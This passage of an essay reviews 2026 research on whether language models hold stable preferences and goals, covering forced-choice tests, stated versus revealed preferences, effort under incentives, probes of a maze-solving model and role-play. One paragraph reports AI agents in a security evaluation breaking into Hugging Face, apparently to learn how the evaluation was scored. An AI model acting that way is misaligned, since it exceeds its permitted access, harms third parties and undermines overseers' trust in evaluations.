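Other papers treat the same behaviour as a fault. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes that choices count as stable revealed preferences only if, among other things, two labels for the same option are equally likely to be chosen. A model that always says "A" fails that condition. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging over both orders can conceal a model that is stuck on one position. A model that answers "A" because it is indifferent should stop doing so when one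 option becomes clearly better, as GPT-4o did, whereas a stuck model should keep answering "A".

Models' choices also depend on wording and language. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average, and reversed between two and six of the choices. Mazeika and colleagues had found strong correlations between GPT-4o's rankings in seven languages. Both results can be right, because a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same while close decisions flip. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models' choices between sooner and later rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the US Federal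 Reserve, found that most models split money equally in simple games, but hiding the social context pushed their choices towards maximising payoffs.

We could conclude that each model has several rankings and that the prompt selects one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes this approach. It is a reasonable way to describe the data, but the rankings would have to be few and fixed in advance, because if every prompt could have its own ranking, no answer could count against the theory.

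### What a model says and what it does

If the travel assistant says it prefers trains to planes, we want to know whether that stated preference affects its bookings. The newest experiments suggest that such preferences affect a model's advice much more than its effort.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models ranked possible donation recipients very similarly in pairwise choices and in complete lists, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, their advice on where a user should donate followed their pairwise preferences even more closely, at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low.

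Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no significant effect on longer tasks with tools, but say that this part of the study was too small to detect a weak one.

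Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a stricter test. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed in only one feature, and a panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the prompts.

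| First prompt compared with second | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" (and so on for each task) | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, or no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even the chance to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Urging the models improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Harmful prizes made their work worse, so they didn't ignore the prizes altogether, although their training against harmful requests could explain the decline.

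Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Commenting on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, a reader said it is hard to put lives at stake in an essay task and keep it realistic. One of the researchers agreed, but replied that the models could infer from a more pointed prompt what was expected of them. The doubt about belief applies at least as much to the forced choices, where a model has no reason to think that anyone will get a kayak because of its answer.

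The similarity between asking for advice and asking about preferences best explains these results. "Which charity should I give to?" is nearly the same question as "Which charity do you prefer?", whereas writing a better essay for a charity's sake requires a preference to guide a different kind of behaviour. The travel assistant might therefore recommend some airlines over others without searching any harder on their behalf.

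A model's answers to direct questions can also be misleading about its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the last round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes most consistently in the model's own payoff. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) report that the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how the questions are asked, and criticise heavy reliance on forced choices between two options.

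### A goal in the prompt and a map inside the model

Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay that applies Dennett's approach to language models, argues that no other way of explaining them works as well in practice, and that a model's goal depends on the task it receives. This seems right for the travel assistant. If we say it is "trying to book a cheap room near the harbour", we can predict its searches on many different websites, and nobody could write an equivalent rule from the model's weights. But saying that a system "wants" something predicts little until we say what else the system can do. As a reader of the essay points out, we also say that a thermostat "wants" a warm room without expecting it to make long-term plans.

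Arghal and colleagues, whose model went after useless keys, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it complete maps of mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and had it move one step at a time. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the goal's location guided the moves rather than some quirk of the layout.

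Failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have been trying to reach the right square but had the maze's layout wrong. The researchers therefore trained a *probe*, a small separate network used to extract information from the model's internal activity. It correctly identified the contents of about 70% or more of the squares, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map extracted by the probe.

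That is some evidence for a goal pursued with imperfect beliefs, but it is weaker than it looks. Often two of the four possible moves are equally good, so a move that is wrong in the real maze has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. The real maze also predicted the moves better than the decoded one did (about 87% against 83%). If the decoded map were guiding the model, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's map is blurred and that choosing one square for the goal loses information. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps predicted the moves better than the real one, although allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

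The model's internal activity also contained information about its plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the probe was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves before the reasoning than after it.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it answered. Replacing every layer where the model reads the maze is much like showing it another maze, so we still don't know which part, if any, plays the role of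 the goal.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators faced a similar problem in inferring what the agents were trying to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

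### When an action has a new effect

The causal test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Engineers usually freeze a language model's weights before people use it. Suppose an assistant built on such a model uses an airline's website, and the Hold button starts buying tickets instead of reserving seats. The weights won't change, but if someone adds a sentence about the button to the prompt, the assistant may stop pressing it for travellers who only want to reserve a seat. It is an open question whether changing behaviour in this way satisfies the test.

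Whether a language model agent passes the test depends on what we call the policy, as with the self-reversing thermostat. If we follow Everitt and treat each booking as a round, the message changes the policy for later rounds. The model together with its growing prompt can therefore pass, but the weights alone cannot. The agent loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless the program saves it in memory.

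One objection is that a sentence in a prompt might be only a more elaborate version of the switch marked "heat" and "cool" on many thermostats. If the owner installs an air conditioner and moves the switch, the thermostat runs the machine in hot weather instead of cold. We wouldn't say that the thermostat had adapted, because its designer foresaw the change and prepared a response. The best answer is that a language model can respond sensibly to changes that nobody prepared for, though experiments are needed to show how far this is true. A stronger test would leave the sentence out and see whether the assistant worked out what the button did from an unexpected charge.

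Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows how much we could learn from such experiments. If we know an agent's goals, and the agent is told about each change in its environment and always responds with a nearly optimal policy, we can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of the part of the world that matters to those goals. We do this by varying a probability and seeing where the agent switches from one action to another.

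Suppose the assistant's only aim is to minimize the expected cost. An ordinary ticket costs $300, and a flexible one costs $360 but gives a full refund if the traveller cancels. If the chance of cancelling is *c*, the flexible ticket costs 360 × (1 − *c*) on average, so it is cheaper when *c* is above one sixth. If the assistant switches only at one quarter, it is acting as though the refund were $240, because 360 − 0.25 × 240 = 300. The theorem doesn't show whether or where the system stores this belief.

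This works only if we know the goal. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues instead infer the goal. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be for the decision to make sense. This helps in cases like Romeo's, where we would misread the choice without knowing his beliefs, but only if the model based its decision on the probabilities it stated.

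Existing experiments are close to the causal test but not quite the same. Arghal and colleagues' model picked up the key in every run where the key opened a door on the way to the goal, but seldom in the mazes without a door. The same weights thus produced different behaviour when picking up the key had a different effect. But the maze also looked different, so the model may have learned from other games that doors need keys. A cleaner experiment would keep the door and tell the model that the key now locks it.

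*Utility Engineering* contains less encouraging evidence. Mazeika and colleagues examined 20 small scenarios in which one state makes another more likely, such as hard work leading to promotion. Larger models tended to value the first state in proportion to how much they valued what it led to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, so that hard work made promotion *less* likely. The models' values fitted the usual effects of hard work rather than the altered ones. A travel assistant with the same weakness might still treat a harmful Hold button as harmless because Hold buttons usually are.

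### The model and the character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the helpful travel assistant is a role that the model has learned from text and further training, and the role's goals don't belong to the model, just as Macbeth's ambition doesn't belong to the actor who plays him.

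Some evidence suggests that a language model's preferences depend on the role it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told one model that it was various American politicians and repeated the forced choices for each. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same weights produced all these rankings, so the rankings can hardly all be preferences of the weights themselves. However, Slama and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which models' value orientations stayed stable across many personas, so a role may not replace all of a model's values.

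The usual reply is that a character with tools has real effects. An assistant playing a generous host charges the traveller's actual card, whereas an actor playing a thief gives the wallet back after the performance. Shanahan and colleagues accept that role-played goals can do as much harm as real ones. The character's goals are therefore the ones to study when predicting what the system will do. They are also the system's preferences while the role lasts, on what Bergemann and colleagues call the metaphorical reading of preferences.

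The comparison with an actor also assumes that whoever plays the role has goals of their own. An actor playing Macbeth wants applause or wages, so we can say that Macbeth's ambition isn't hers. It isn't clear that a language model has any goals besides those of the character it plays. If it has none, calling the character's goals "not its own" may mean only that another prompt would have produced different ones.

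This still leaves open how much of a character's behavior the model reproduces. A model convincingly playing someone who cared about saving 1,000 lives would try harder on an essay if those lives depended on it. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models stated a preference for saving the lives but wrote much the same essay whether or not lives depended on it.
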